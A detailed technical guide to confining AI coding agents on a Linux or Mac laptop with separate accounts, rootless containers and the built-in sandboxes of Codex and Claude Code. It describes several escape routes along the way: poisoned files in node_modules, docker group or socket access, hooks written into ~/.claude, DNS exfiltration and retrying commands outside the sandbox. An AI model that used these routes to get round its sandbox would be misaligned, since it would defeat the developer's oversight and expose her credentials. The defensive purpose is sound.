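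The agent can also use the internet as freely as alice can. NVIDIA lists network limits as mandatory but only recommends running the agent as its own user. A separate account makes these limits easier to write, because Linux's firewall can select traffic by user number. PyPI's description gives four rules that send the agent's web traffic through a filtering proxy, allow name lookups and block everything else. As printed, the last rule appears to block the redirected traffic too, so alice would have to add a rule that accepts the proxy's port. The rules also don't cover IPv6 addresses. NVIDIA advises restricting name lookups to trusted servers, because a program can hide stolen data in the lookups.

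Both accounts share one kernel, so a flaw in it could give the agent root. One Claude user, writing on Illuminated Computing, worries about such flaws and now installs updates by hand more often, on top of automatic security updates. If he can't get rootless Docker working under Claude's account, he will probably give Claude its own computer.

Harmful code in a shared project can run with the developer's rights without exploiting a software flaw. OpenAI describes how an agent could alter the copy of Prettier, a program that formats source code, in the project's installed libraries. Git usually ignores those libraries, so the developer might not see the change when she reviews the agent's work. If her editor runs that copy of Prettier whenever she saves a file, the altered code runs with her rights. OpenAI was describing its own sandbox, but a directory shared between two accounts has the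 same weakness. NVIDIA also warns about project settings files that list commands for an agent to run, because a malicious one affects everyone who clones the repository.

Separate clones keep the agent's installed libraries away from alice, but she still runs whatever she merges. In *Running Claude Code as yourself …*, the developer's editor starts the application through a script that runs it as aicoder, so new code runs with the agent's rights even when the developer starts it. Alice can do the same for the shop and its tests with `sudo -u agent`. Her editor's extensions still run as her, so she should install tools such as Prettier where the agent can't write.

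## How do rootless containers work, and what do they protect?

The agent's new account has no sudo rights and isn't in the docker group, so it can't start a container for the shop's test database. Rootless containers solve this because their engine (the software that creates containers) and all their processes run without root rights on the host. This means alice can let the agent create any number of containers without giving it root.

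Rootless containers depend on the user namespace, a Linux kernel feature that can give a process different user and group IDs inside the container than on the host (Linux man-pages, *user_namespaces(7)*). A process can therefore be root (user ID 0) inside the container while the host treats it as an ordinary user.

Most images need this because their software is written to start as root. A package installer sets the owners of the files it unpacks. The usual PostgreSQL image starts as root, corrects the ownership of its data directory and then switches to a less powerful user. An ordinary account on the host can't change file owners or switch users in this way. Inside a user namespace, the process has root's capabilities, but only over what belongs to the namespace, such as the container's own network settings and the files of mapped users. It therefore can't set the laptop's clock or load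 a kernel module.

### Subordinate user numbers

Without help, an ordinary account can map only its own number into a namespace. A container usually needs several users, so Linux reserves a block of extra numbers for each account in the file `/etc/subuid`. Alice's line might read:

`alice:100000:65536`

The three fields are the account, the first number in its block and the size of the block, so alice has 100000 to 165535. A similar file, `/etc/subgid`, reserves group numbers. Nobody logs in with these numbers, and they own no files until a container creates some. Most distributions assign a block when an administrator creates an account. The blocks must not overlap, or a process in one account's container could reach files belonging to another account's container.

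When alice starts a rootless container, the engine sets up the mapping roughly like this:

1. It creates a process in a new user namespace, which has no mapping yet.
2. It calls two small helper programs, `newuidmap` and `newgidmap`. Ubuntu's manual page explains that `newuidmap` checks the requested numbers against `/etc/subuid` before it writes the mapping.
3. The process, now root inside the namespace, sets up the container's own view of files, processes and network.
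4. It starts the program from the image.

The helpers need more rights than alice has, because they write a mapping that she can't write. According to Docker's *Rootless mode*, its rootless mode uses no other programs with such extra rights.

### The mapping worked out

According to Docker's *UID/GID mapping*, root in a rootless container becomes the host account that runs Docker. Any other container user *n* becomes the first subordinate number plus *n* − 1. Alice is user 1000 and her subordinate numbers start at 100000, so root in her container is user 1000 on the host, user 1 is 100000, and user 33, which Debian uses for web servers, is 100000 + 32 = 100032. Podman, another container engine, uses the same mapping by default.

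The table compares this with default Docker, and with an option called userns-remap that uses the same block of numbers.

| User in the container | Host number, default Docker | Host number, userns-remap | Host number, rootless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (root) | 0 | 100000 | 1000 |
| 1 | 1 | 100001 | 100000 |
| 33 | 33 | 100033 | 100032 |
| 65535 | 65535 | 165535 | 165534 |

The kernel checks file permissions using the host user ID. Suppose alice, who is user 1000 on the host, shares a project directory with her rootless container, and a file she owns in it has mode 600. The container's root can open the file because it is also user 1000 on the host, and inside the container the file appears to belong to root. The container's user 33 can't open it, because that user is 100032 on the host and mode 600 grants access only to the owner.

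Root normally ignores permission bits, but root in a rootless container can do so only for files whose owner and group are both in the mapping. The laptop's password file belongs to the real root, which isn't in the mapping, so the container's root can't read it even if alice shares the whole disk with the container.

The mapping can also leave alice with files she can't delete. If the database runs as user 999 in its container, the files it writes to a shared directory belong to user 100998 on the host. Alice can remove them without sudo by running `podman unshare rm -r` followed by the directory's name, because `podman unshare` runs the command inside her user namespace, where she is root over all her subordinate numbers.

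### Remapping under a root daemon

Userns-remap leaves Docker's daemon running as root and changes only how user and group IDs in containers map to IDs on the host. Docker introduced it in version 1.10 and leaves it off by default. An administrator can turn it on with one line in the daemon's settings, preferably on a new installation, because Docker hides existing images and containers while it is on.

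If a process escapes its container, userns-remap protects alice's files better than rootless mode does. Under userns-remap, root in the container has the host user ID 100000, which owns nothing in her home directory, whereas root in her rootless container has her own user ID.

But userns-remap doesn't limit whoever sends requests to the daemon. The daemon can still do anything root can, and Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace* describes a flag that turns off remapping for a single container. An agent in the docker group could use that flag, so membership in the group still amounts to root access. Remapping helps an administrator who starts containers personally and distrusts the software in them, but it doesn't help alice confine an agent that starts its own containers.

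The user ID mapping also makes it harder to share files with the container. Alice's project belongs to user 1000, so container root, as user 100000, can't write to it unless she changes the permissions. Docker recommends avoiding such sharing where possible.

### What a process can reach if it gets out

A process that escapes a rootless container has at most the rights of the account that started the container. According to Podman's *userns.container.md*, in the default mode a process from the container can do whatever that account's other programs can do on the host. The protection therefore depends on which account alice uses to start the container.

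| How the container runs | What an escaped root process can reach | What an agent can get through requests to the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Default Docker daemon | Potentially the whole machine | Everything root can do |
| Docker daemon with userns-remap | Files open to every account | Everything root can do |
| Rootless, under alice's account | All of alice's files | Alice's rights |
| Rootless, under the agent's account | The agent's home and whatever alice shares with it | The agent's rights |

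If alice runs the engine under her own account, the operating system and bob's home directory are safe, but only the container protects her login keys and photographs from a malicious library in the tests. If she runs it under the agent's account, a process that escapes the container still can't open her home directory, which is closed to other accounts. Setting up both a rootless engine and a separate account takes longer, but it protects the system and her files.

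A recent Podman flaw shows why the second barrier matters. A checkpoint image stores a paused container so that Podman can resume it later. According to Releasebot's *Podman Release Notes* (2026), running one could disable all sandboxing, including limits that the user had set on the command line. Podman fixed this on 29 September 2026 in versions 6.1.3 and 5.8.8 by stopping `podman run` from starting such images. An agent that picked a malicious image could have triggered the flaw while trying to start a test database. Rootless Podman runs without root rights, so the image's program should have gained at most the rights of the account that ran it, which for alice's account would have included access to her keys.

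Podman can also leave the account that started the container out of the user ID mapping, with `--userns=nomap`. Root in the container then maps to a subordinate user ID, much as it does under Docker's userns-remap, but without a daemon running as root. This suits a test database, which doesn't need to write to the project, but not an agent that has to edit the code.

### Podman or Docker

Rootless Docker still has a daemon and a socket, but both belong to one user account. If the agent runs as user 1001, its socket is `/run/user/1001/docker.sock`. Any program running as that user can send requests through the socket, and the daemon carries them out with that user's rights.

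Podman doesn't need a daemon. When the agent uses `podman run`, Podman creates the container itself and leaves a small process running to monitor it.

| | Rootless Docker | Rootless Podman |
|---|---|---|
| Background service | One daemon for each account | None by default |
| Socket | Always, while the daemon runs | Only if the user starts an optional service |
| Set-up after installing the packages | A script for each account | None, if the account has subordinate numbers |
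| Docker commands and scripts | Work once the client has the right socket | Mostly work with `podman` in place of `docker` |
| Tools that use Docker's socket | Work with the new address | Need the optional service and sometimes fail |
| Matching user numbers in a shared project | Fixed mapping | Adjustable with `--userns` |

Compatibility matters most for projects that already use Docker. Some test libraries start their own containers by sending requests to the Docker socket. Podman's optional service accepts such requests, and the Podman project announced better support for them in version 6.0. Locati (2026), in *On Podman 6 and weeding out legacy*, dates that release to 24 June and expects no trouble on his own servers because he already used the newer components it requires. But the notes for version 6.2.0, published on 10 November, still list more than a dozen additions and corrections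 to this part of Podman. If the shop's tests rely on Docker's socket or a complicated Compose file, rootless Docker will probably cause fewer unexpected problems. For a new project, or an agent that only needs a database, Podman is simpler.

### Installing either one for the agent

On Ubuntu, alice can install Podman with `sudo apt install podman`, and the agent's account can then use it. She should check that `/etc/subuid` and `/etc/subgid` each have a line for the agent, because Podman commands can easily fail without those lines.

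Rootless Docker takes a few more steps. With Docker's own packages, they are:

1. Alice installs the packages `uidmap`, `docker-ce-rootless-extras` and `systemd-container` with sudo.
2. She opens a full login session as the agent with `sudo machinectl shell agent@`.
3. In that session she runs `dockerd-rootless-setuptool.sh install`, which creates the daemon as a user service and points the client at its socket.
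4. She runs `docker info` there and checks that "rootless" appears under the security options.
5. Back in her own shell, she runs `sudo loginctl enable-linger agent` if the daemon should start with the laptop and keep running after the agent's session ends.

The second step is easy to get wrong because a shell opened with `sudo -iu agent` can run a coding agent but doesn't connect to the service manager that rootless Docker needs. Docker's *Troubleshooting* lists the resulting error and recommends `machinectl` or an SSH login instead. Podman's resource limits also depend on this service manager, so alice should log in the same way for either engine.

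Docker suggests disabling the system-wide daemon as well. Otherwise, the set-up script in step 3 needs a `--force` option, and a client with the wrong address may try to connect to the root daemon. The agent isn't in the docker group, so it would only get an error.

Ubuntu's own Docker package keeps the rootless set-up script in a different directory. In *The docker group is root*, a developer reports that setting up rootless Docker on Ubuntu 26.04 took about ten minutes and that he notices no difference in daily use. His script ended with an error, but only because it couldn't yet find the new socket. He also warns that the environment variable `DOCKER_HOST` overrides the client's saved address, so setting both can silently send commands to the wrong daemon.

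### A container for the agent

So far, the agent has run in its account and started containers for other programs. Alice can also put the agent itself in a container. It then sees only the directories she shares, not everything in its account's home. She builds an image called `shop-agent` with the language, the shop's libraries and Claude Code, and starts it from the agent's account:

```
podman run --rm -it \
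  --userns=keep-id \
  --cap-drop=all \
  --security-opt=no-new-privileges \
  --memory=8g --pids-limit=1000 \
  -v /home/agent/shop:/work -w /work \
  -v agent-settings:/settings:U -e HOME=/settings \
  shop-agent claude
```

The first `-v` shares the agent's clone of the web shop and nothing else from the home directory. The second attaches a volume (storage that Podman manages), where Claude Code can keep its login and settings between sessions. `--rm` deletes the container when it exits, which removes any damage the agent has done to the container's system. It also removes any tools the agent has installed outside these two places, so a tool it needs every day belongs in the image.

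| Setting | What it limits | What may stop working |
|---|---|---|
| `--cap-drop=all` | Root's special powers inside the container | Installing system packages; servers that switch users |
| `--security-opt=no-new-privileges` | Programs that raise their own rights | Sudo inside the container |
| `--memory=8g` | Memory for the whole container | Large builds |
| `--pids-limit=1000` | The number of processes | Heavily parallel tests |

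Docker recommends removing every capability that a program doesn't explicitly need, and a coding agent that edits files and runs tests normally needs none. The values for the memory and process limits are only starting points. These limits don't protect any data, but without them a runaway test can freeze alice's laptop.

`--userns=keep-id` gives the agent the same user ID inside the container as outside. By default, a process in a rootless container often runs as root inside it, and Claude Code won't run as root on Linux and macOS when prompts are switched off. Alice could create an ordinary user in the image, but the default mapping would give that user a subordinate ID that can't write to the project. With `keep-id`, the agent is user 1001 both inside and outside, so Claude Code starts and the files it creates belong to the agent's account. Docker's description of its rootless mapping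 doesn't include this option, which seems to me a good reason to prefer Podman for this job.

Podman versions before 6.2.0 had a bug in this option. If the image named a user, the container could run as that user instead. Alice can run `id -u` in the container to check that it prints 1001.

The command assumes a separate clone owned by the agent's account. If she instead uses a directory shared through the group shopdev, the agent may no longer be able to read it, because a rootless container drops the account's extra groups by default. Podman's `--group-add keep-groups` option keeps them. On Fedora and similar systems, SELinux, another access control system, may also block the shared directory until she adds `:Z` to that `-v` option, which labels the directory for this container alone.

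The agent's container should not have access to a container engine's socket. With the root daemon's socket, the agent would have root access to the laptop. A rootless socket would give it less access, but the agent could still use it to start a second container that mounts the account's whole home directory. Without a socket, the agent can't start its own database, so alice starts one in a separate container. She creates a private network with `podman network create shop-net` and adds `--network shop-net` to both containers, so the agent can reach the database by its container's name.

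Anthropic's checklist for such a container covers what it can write to, which credentials it can reach and where it can send data. Alice's command handles the first of these well. The agent can write to its clone and its own settings, though she still has to review the code before she runs it. The credentials need more care, because the agent's login is in its volume and people often leave passwords in code directories. Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a project can expose them. A separate clone helps because Git usually ignores the `.env` file and doesn't copy it.

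The command doesn't limit outgoing traffic. For stricter control, Anthropic describes a container with no network, whose only route out is a socket connected to a proxy on the host. The proxy can allow chosen addresses and add credentials that the agent never sees. A firewall rule for the agent's account is less work and normally covers its rootless containers too, because the program that carries their traffic runs under that account. If a container shares the host's network, its processes open their own connections, some under subordinate user IDs, so the rule should cover those IDs too.

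### Current limits on ports, storage and speed

Rootless engines can't do everything that root's can. Podman attributes many of the restrictions to the kernel and doesn't expect to solve them itself.

| Area | Rootless Docker | Rootless Podman |
|---|---|---|
| Ports below 1024 | Refused unless root changes a setting | The same |
| Network | Default drivers slow for outgoing traffic, fast for published ports | Some connections between containers need extra settings |
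| Fast storage | Linux kernel 5.11 or later | Linux kernel 5.12 or later |
| Home directory on a network drive (NFS) | Not supported for images and containers | Not supported |
| Memory and process limits | Need cgroup v2 and systemd | The same |
| User numbers | 65,536, enough for most images | Images with higher numbers fail |
| Not supported | AppArmor, checkpoints, overlay networks | Checkpoints, new device nodes |

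Cgroup v2 is the current version of the kernel feature that limits resource use, and systemd is the program that manages services on most distributions. Any recent Ubuntu or Fedora has both, along with a new enough kernel. On an older kernel, container engines fall back on slower storage.

The network is slower because an ordinary program has to carry traffic that the kernel would otherwise handle. Docker rates the speed only with labels such as "slow" and "fast", so we can't tell how much longer a download would take. The delay probably matters little for the shop's tests, which exchange small amounts of data with a database on the same machine, but alice would notice it when pulling a large image or a big set of libraries. Since version 29.5, Docker lets a rootless container avoid the delay by using the host's network directly. But Docker warns that this may be undesirable for security,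 and it would also let the agent reach services that accept connections only from the laptop itself.

Rootless containers can also use more disk space. According to Podman, accounts can't easily share images, so if alice and the agent both use the same large image, the laptop usually stores it twice.

### The case against unprivileged user namespaces

Some security engineers think that ordinary accounts shouldn't be able to create user namespaces. Root's powers inside a namespace are limited, but they let a process reach parts of the kernel that are otherwise closed to ordinary accounts, such as the code that sets up networks and firewalls. Programmers wrote much of that code assuming that only an administrator would call it. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, argues that even a perfect implementation of user namespaces would add risk, because any user could then exploit bugs in the newly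 exposed code.

Canonical cites a report that 44% of the kernel exploits Google saw required unprivileged user namespaces. Google collected these exploits through a programme that pays researchers for them, so the figure doesn't measure the share of attacks on ordinary laptops that use the feature. It does show that the risk is real, but more than half of the exploits would have worked with the feature turned off.

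Edera's *User Namespaces Are Not a Security Boundary* reports that a process in an unprivileged container on a cloud cluster could reach 8 of 40 tested kernel operations without user namespaces and about 29 with them, an increase of 262%. Edera sells stronger isolation and is mainly worried about clusters where several customers share a kernel. The count also depends on which 40 operations Edera chose, and a reachable operation isn't necessarily faulty. Still, I see no reason to doubt that user namespaces let a process reach more kernel operations.

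iximiuz Labs separates the ways in which a container can fail. If somebody configures it badly or the engine has a flaw, the mapping helps, because the escaped process has few rights on the host. A flaw in the kernel itself is different, and user namespaces may make one easier to reach. There have been several in 2026. When LWN's *Dirty Frag* reported one in May that gave immediate root access on all major distributions, an exploit was already public and no patches existed. Against such a flaw, a separate account and a rootless container may both fail at once.

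### What distributions have done

Linux distributions have different defaults for user namespaces. Debian added a switch that turns them off only for ordinary users. On other distributions, according to a discussion hosted by Openwall (2024), administrators have to set the limit on the total number of user namespaces to zero, which can also stop root from starting containers. trackr.live's *Ubuntu’s userns Mediation Is a Tripwire, Not a Wall* reports that Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 shipped with that limit at zero for years, while Fedora enabled user namespaces early.

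Since version 24.04, Ubuntu has by default restricted user namespaces without blocking them entirely. A program without a suitable profile in AppArmor, Ubuntu's access control system, may create a user namespace but gets none of the capabilities that make it useful. Programs that need these capabilities, such as container engines, have profiles that allow them. Docker's packages rely on such a profile, but if alice installs rootless Docker with the download script, she has to add one by hand.

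According to Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction*, the restriction doesn't stop kernel exploits directly, but reduces the amount of code that they can attack. In *three bypasses of Ubuntu unprivileged user namespace restrictions* (2025), the security company Qualys reported that a local attacker could get around it in three ways. The restriction also protects alice less once she has installed a rootless engine, because the agent can use the engine's permission.

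### The reply, and what it means for an agent

Defenders of user namespaces answer that turning them off creates other risks. Browsers use them to isolate web pages, and Flatpak uses them to isolate the desktop applications it installs. Without them, these programs have to use helpers that run with root's rights or give up some of their isolation. A participant in Openwall's discussion described the choice as a trade between the attack surface of the kernel and that of ordinary programs. Ubuntu calls disabling user namespaces completely an emergency measure because it breaks so much, including container engines. It would also break bubblewrap, the program that Claude Code's built-in sandbox uses on Linux.

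Whether to turn off user namespaces depends on what would replace them. On a server that runs a few known programs and no rootless containers, turning them off disrupts little and removes a real risk. Alice's agent needs containers, and her alternatives are adding it to the docker group or typing a password for every request. A rootless engine is clearly better than the docker group, because the agent would need an unpatched kernel bug and a working exploit to get the root access to the host that the group gives it directly. On most distributions the desktop already relies on user namespaces, so using them for the agent adds little new exposure.

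Alice can reduce the remaining risk by installing kernel updates promptly and restarting afterwards, since the old kernel keeps running until she restarts. If the agent has to run code she has strong reasons to distrust, it should have a virtual machine, because a shared kernel isn't enough protection.

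## How can an agent be confined to one working directory?

A separate account and a rootless container both move the agent out of alice's usual environment, so she has to bring tools, code and logins to it. A sandbox leaves the agent under her account, where these are already set up, and limits what its commands can read, write and connect to. Codex and Claude Code each include a sandbox, which takes minutes to turn on.

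### A starting directory is not a boundary

If alice starts the agent in `~/shop`, its commands can still read her login keys in `~/.ssh`. Adding "stay inside this directory" to the project's instructions doesn't enforce that limit. The model would usually comply, but a prompt injection may cause it not to, and the instructions have no effect on a test runner.

*The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar article by the head of Coder, which sells development environments, describes a March 2026 draft scale for comparing sandboxes. A limit that a process can ignore scores 1 out of 4, and one that the kernel enforces and the process can't undo scores 3. A starting directory would score 0 because it doesn't restrict the process.

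### How bubblewrap and Seatbelt enforce a boundary

On Linux, both agents use bubblewrap, a small program that starts another program with a restricted view of the system. It relies on user namespaces, so it doesn't need root. When Codex runs the web shop's tests, the steps are roughly these:

1. Codex starts bubblewrap with a list of directories and the test command.
2. Bubblewrap asks the kernel for a new, empty view of the file system that only this command and its descendants will see.
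3. It attaches the laptop's disk to that view as read-only, attaches `~/shop` again with write access, and then attaches `~/shop/.git` on top as read-only.
4. It gives the command its own list of processes and a network with no way out.
5. A seccomp filter, which makes the kernel refuse chosen kinds of request, closes some remaining routes, and the tests start.

A test that now tries to add a line to alice's shell start-up file gets a "Read-only file system" error. Marking the file writable doesn't help, because the restriction is set on the view, not the file.

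On macOS, Codex uses the built-in sandbox, Seatbelt. It passes a profile, which is a list of rules, to `sandbox-exec`, which applies the profile and starts the command. The kernel then checks each attempt to open or change a file against the profile, without creating a separate view of the filesystem. Willison (2025) describes `sandbox-exec` as little known and "grossly under-documented". The lack of documentation makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a profile is sound.

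On both systems, every process that a command starts gets the same limits as the command itself. OpenAI names Git, package managers and test runners as examples. NVIDIA considers it essential to limit these processes too, because attackers often get around a list of forbidden commands by using a permitted tool to call a forbidden one.

Seatbelt checks its rules at each write, so a rule that protects Git's hooks also covers a repository that the agent creates during a session. Bubblewrap, however, can protect only the paths identified when it builds the sandbox's view of the filesystem. According to Anthropic, the protection in its Linux sandbox reliably covers the top level of the project, covers nested copies only if a shallow search finds them, and doesn't cover anything created later in the session.

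### The defaults of Codex and Claude Code

The table lists the Linux and macOS defaults as the two companies documented them between May and November 2026, mainly in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| When the sandbox is on | From the start | Once alice turns it on with `/sandbox` or in the settings |
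| Writes | The workspace and temporary directories such as `/tmp` | The working directory |
| Reads | Nearly everything alice's account can read | Nearly everything, including `~/.ssh` |
| Network | Off | No domain allowed in advance; each new one needs approval |
| Protected files | `.git`, and `.codex` and `.agents` if they exist, are read-only | Claude Code's settings files are read-only |
| A command needs more | Codex asks for approval | Claude may retry the command outside the sandbox, normally after approval |
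| The sandbox cannot start | In a container that blocks it, OpenAI advises relying on the container and switching the sandbox off | A warning appears and commands run without a sandbox |

These defaults apply to Codex in a folder under version control, where alice can usually undo a bad edit. In other folders, the recommended Codex mode is read-only and requires approval for every change. Codex also makes the `.git` directory read-only, so a commit has to run outside the sandbox to write there.

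By default, Claude Code still runs when its sandbox can't start, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. On Ubuntu, the sandbox needs the packages `bubblewrap` and `socat`. From version 24.04, it may also need an AppArmor profile that lets bubblewrap create user namespaces. If a package is missing and alice overlooks the warning, the agent runs with all her rights. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` stops Claude Code from starting without the sandbox.

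GitLab, a platform for hosting and building code, uses Anthropic's sandbox for its own agents and had the same problem. If a job can't create the namespaces the sandbox needs, the agent runs unprotected and a warning appears in the log. GitLab says a job "can run fine and still be unprotected", and version 19.6 added a setting that stops such jobs.

Alice should therefore test the boundary by asking the agent to run `touch ~/sandbox-test`, `ls ~/.ssh` and `curl -I https://example.com`. With the default settings, `touch` should fail, `ls` should list her key files, and `curl` should fail or bring up a prompt. If the agent offers to repeat a failed command outside the sandbox, she should decline, since that would defeat the test.

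### Why most reads stay open

OpenAI leaves reads unrestricted so that builds keep working, which lets every command read alice's login keys and stored passwords. While the network is off, a command can't send them anywhere itself. But its output goes to the model, and Anthropic notes that a sandbox doesn't change what the agent sends to the company that runs the model.

Because reads are unrestricted, only the network limit keeps alice's keys secret. If she lets one installation script run outside the sandbox, that script can read the keys and send them away. When Anthropic introduced its sandbox in October 2025, it claimed that a hijacked Claude Code could no longer steal login keys. But in later documentation, it warned that the default leaves `~/.ssh` readable and recommended adding such directories to a list of denied reads.

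Codex can deny reads through permission profiles, a beta feature that OpenAI's *Permissions* describes. For the web shop, alice could put this in Codex's settings file:

```toml
default_permissions = "shop"

[permissions.shop.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"
":slash_tmp" = "write"
"~/.nvm" = "read"

[permissions.shop.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "write"
".git" = "read"
".codex" = "read"
".agents" = "read"
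"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

Here `:minimal` stands for the system files that common tools need, and `~/.nvm` holds versions of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. Commands can't read the rest of her home directory or the `.env` files inside the project. She may have to add a few more directories before every build works. The profile has no effect if any settings file that Codex loads contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, or if she starts Codex with `--sandbox`.

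The equivalent for Claude Code goes in the project's `.claude/settings.json`:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": [".", "~/.nvm"]
    }
  }
}
```

The third setting stops Claude from retrying failed commands outside the sandbox. The dot means the project directory only in this file. In alice's personal settings it would mean `~/.claude`, so the agent's commands couldn't read the project. This configuration leaves the project's `.env` file readable, so the real passwords should be stored somewhere else.

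The three prototypes from Willison's firm instead run the agent's commands in a separate Linux environment that contains only the folders alice has allowed, so there is no need to block reads of her other files. Her own tools aren't there either, which is the drawback OpenAI wanted to avoid.

### What Claude Code's command sandbox leaves out

The settings above restrict shell commands. A Claude Code session also has built-in tools that read and edit files, and it may have MCP servers and hooks. MCP servers are programs that connect the agent to outside tools, such as a database or an issue tracker. Hooks are commands that run automatically at certain events, such as formatting a file after each edit.

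| Part of the session | Command sandbox | Sandbox runtime around the whole session |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and the programs they start | Covered | Covered |
| Built-in file tools | Not covered; permission rules apply | Covered |
| MCP servers that run on the laptop | Not covered | Covered |
| Hooks | Not covered | Covered |
| Alice's editor and her other terminals | Not covered | Not covered |

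An entry in `denyRead` therefore stops a shell command from printing alice's keys but doesn't stop the built-in reading tool. A permission rule that denies `Read` for `~/.ssh` blocks both, because Claude Code adds such rules to the sandbox's list. Neither setting limits an MCP server, which starts with all of alice's rights.

Shell commands in the sandbox still inherit alice's environment variables, including any access tokens. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` removes credentials for Anthropic and the cloud providers. Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox, so Anthropic suggests listing `docker *` as an exception that runs outside it. If alice is in the docker group, that exception gives the agent a way to get root access. If she runs a rootless engine under her account, it gives the agent her own rights, including all the access the sandbox was meant to withhold.

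Anthropic considers the command sandbox insufficient for sessions that nobody watches. For those it offers the sandbox runtime, a separate program called `srt` that applies bubblewrap or Seatbelt to the whole Claude Code process. It is still a research preview. Alice sets it up like this:

1. She installs `srt` in a directory that the agent won't be able to write to, since otherwise the agent could alter its own sandbox.
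2. In `~/.srt-settings.json` she allows writes to the project, to Claude Code's own files (`~/.claude` and `~/.claude.json`) and to the temporary directory.
3. In the same file she allows connections to Anthropic's servers and to whatever else the work needs.
4. She opens the project directory and runs `srt claude`.

If the settings file is missing, the runtime starts with no network access and almost no write access. If the file is invalid, the runtime doesn't start. Both are better ways to handle a failure than the command sandbox's warning.

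The second step leaves a gap because Claude Code has to write to `~/.claude`, which also holds settings that it loads at the next start. A session that can change those settings could add a hook, and the hook would run with all of alice's rights the next time she started Claude Code without the runtime. Anthropic therefore advises denying writes to the individual files and directories in `~/.claude` that Claude Code loads its configuration from.

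Codex also applies its sandbox to the commands it starts, and OpenAI shows how to run an MCP server in the same sandbox with the `codex sandbox` command.

### Files written inside and run outside

Even a sandbox that covers the whole agent has to let it write to the project, which alice also uses outside the sandbox. In OpenAI's example, the altered copy of Prettier is in `node_modules`, where a JavaScript project keeps its installed libraries. The agent can write there because the directory is inside the workspace. When alice's editor runs the copy, the harmful code runs outside the sandbox, even though the sandbox has enforced all its rules.

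Several other files in a project work the same way:

| File in the project | What runs or reads it outside the sandbox | Codex default | Sandbox runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git's hooks and settings | Git, when alice commits or runs other commands | Read-only | Read-only at the top of the project |
| The agent's own commands and tool settings | The agent, at its next start | Read-only if `.codex` or `.agents` exists | Mostly read-only at the top of the project |
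| `.devcontainer`, which describes a development container | The editor, when it builds the container | Writable | Writable |
| `node_modules` | The editor and build tools | Writable | Writable |
| Source code, tests and build scripts | Alice, when she runs the shop | Writable | Writable |

The files in the first two rows are easy to protect because an agent rarely needs to change them, but its work requires changing those in the last two. It can't install a library or repair a test without writing code that somebody will later run, so the remaining protection has to come from how alice handles that code.

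### Closing the gaps for the web shop

A separate clone is as useful here as it is with two accounts. Alice can create one with `git clone --no-hardlinks ~/shop ~/agent-shop`, using `--no-hardlinks` so that the two copies don't share files on disk. The agent works in `~/agent-shop`, and her editor opens only `~/shop`. When she collects the agent's commits with `git fetch ~/agent-shop`, Git doesn't copy the altered Prettier. Both copies belong to alice's account, so this works only if the sandbox also denies reads of `~/shop`.

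She should read the changes before she runs anything. The list of libraries, the lock file (which records their exact versions) and the build scripts deserve the most attention, because a short change there can bring in a lot of code. If she has worked in the same directory as the agent, she can run `npm ci` to delete `node_modules` and reinstall the libraries from the lock file. Libraries can run scripts during installation. `npm ci --ignore-scripts` prevents this, but some libraries need those scripts to work. She can also do the first run in a sandbox, with `srt npm test` or, on Linux, `codex sandbox linux npm test`.

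Configuration files need protection from hasty human approval as well as from the agent. GitLab's agent configuration file can contain a set-up script that runs before the sandbox starts and has access to the user's tokens. GitLab reads this file only from a project's main branch, so an agent's change has no effect until somebody merges it. GitLab also recommends requiring a security reviewer to approve changes to the file.

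The network limit is easy to loosen by mistake. In Codex's older settings, `network_access = true` gives commands access to the whole internet unless alice also turns on the `network_proxy` feature and lists the domains she wants to allow. Claude Code sends all traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the requested domain against a list but doesn't inspect encrypted content. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let data out, because anyone can have an account there. A program may also be able to name a permitted domain and reach a different server behind it.

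Alice can avoid most of these decisions by installing the libraries first and then letting the agent work offline. OpenAI does this in its cloud version of Codex, where the setup phase has network access but the agent doesn't by default. The cloud version also removes stored secrets before the agent starts.

The web shop's tests may still fail offline because they need a database on the same laptop. When Codex's proxy is on, it also blocks local addresses unless alice lists the one she needs. Database programs often ignore proxies, so listing the address may not be enough. If so, she has to approve running the tests outside the sandbox or give them a simpler database stored as a file in the project.

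An agent can use a service that requires a credential without holding the credential itself. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has released a sandbox for Macs that does this, according to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026). The agent holds a placeholder, and a gateway replaces it with the real credential as the request leaves. Rules can also depend on what has already happened, for example by blocking web requests once the agent has read a file of customer data. AWS's Marc Brooker concedes that the design adds a lot of code that has to be correct, and that a bug in it could let the agent bypass the rules.

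### NVIDIA's required and recommended controls

NVIDIA treats three controls as mandatory for coding agents and recommends six more.

| Control | Rating | Position with the default sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| Allow network connections only to known destinations | Required | Codex starts with none; Claude Code asks about each new domain, for shell commands |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Required | Both do this for shell commands |
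| Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are | Required | Both protect some of them |
| Prevent reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Possible in both, but not the default |
| Sandbox the editor and everything it starts, under a separate account where possible | Recommended | Neither covers the editor |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel, through virtualization | Recommended | Neither does |
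| Ask every time before an exception | Recommended | Claude Code remembers a domain that alice has approved |
| Keep secrets from the agent by injecting them | Recommended | Claude Code's commands inherit tokens from the environment |
| Clear out old code and secrets from the sandbox | Recommended | Left to alice, since both work in her own directories |

NVIDIA's rule on configuration files is stricter than either product's. Only the developer should be able to change them, by hand, and the agent shouldn't be able to do so even with approval. NVIDIA also wants companies to set limits that a developer can't override. Claude Code only partly supports this. A company can force the sandbox on and fix the permitted domains, but a developer can always add a command to the list of exceptions.

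NVIDIA classes these controls as required because they stop an attacker from sending data out, gaining a lasting foothold or escaping the sandbox. Limiting reads matters less as long as no data can leave, but sooner or later alice will approve a domain or an exception on her laptop that could let data out. Denying reads of her login keys and cloud credentials takes a few lines and rarely breaks a build, so she has good reason to treat it as required too.

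## When does an agent need a virtual machine of its own?

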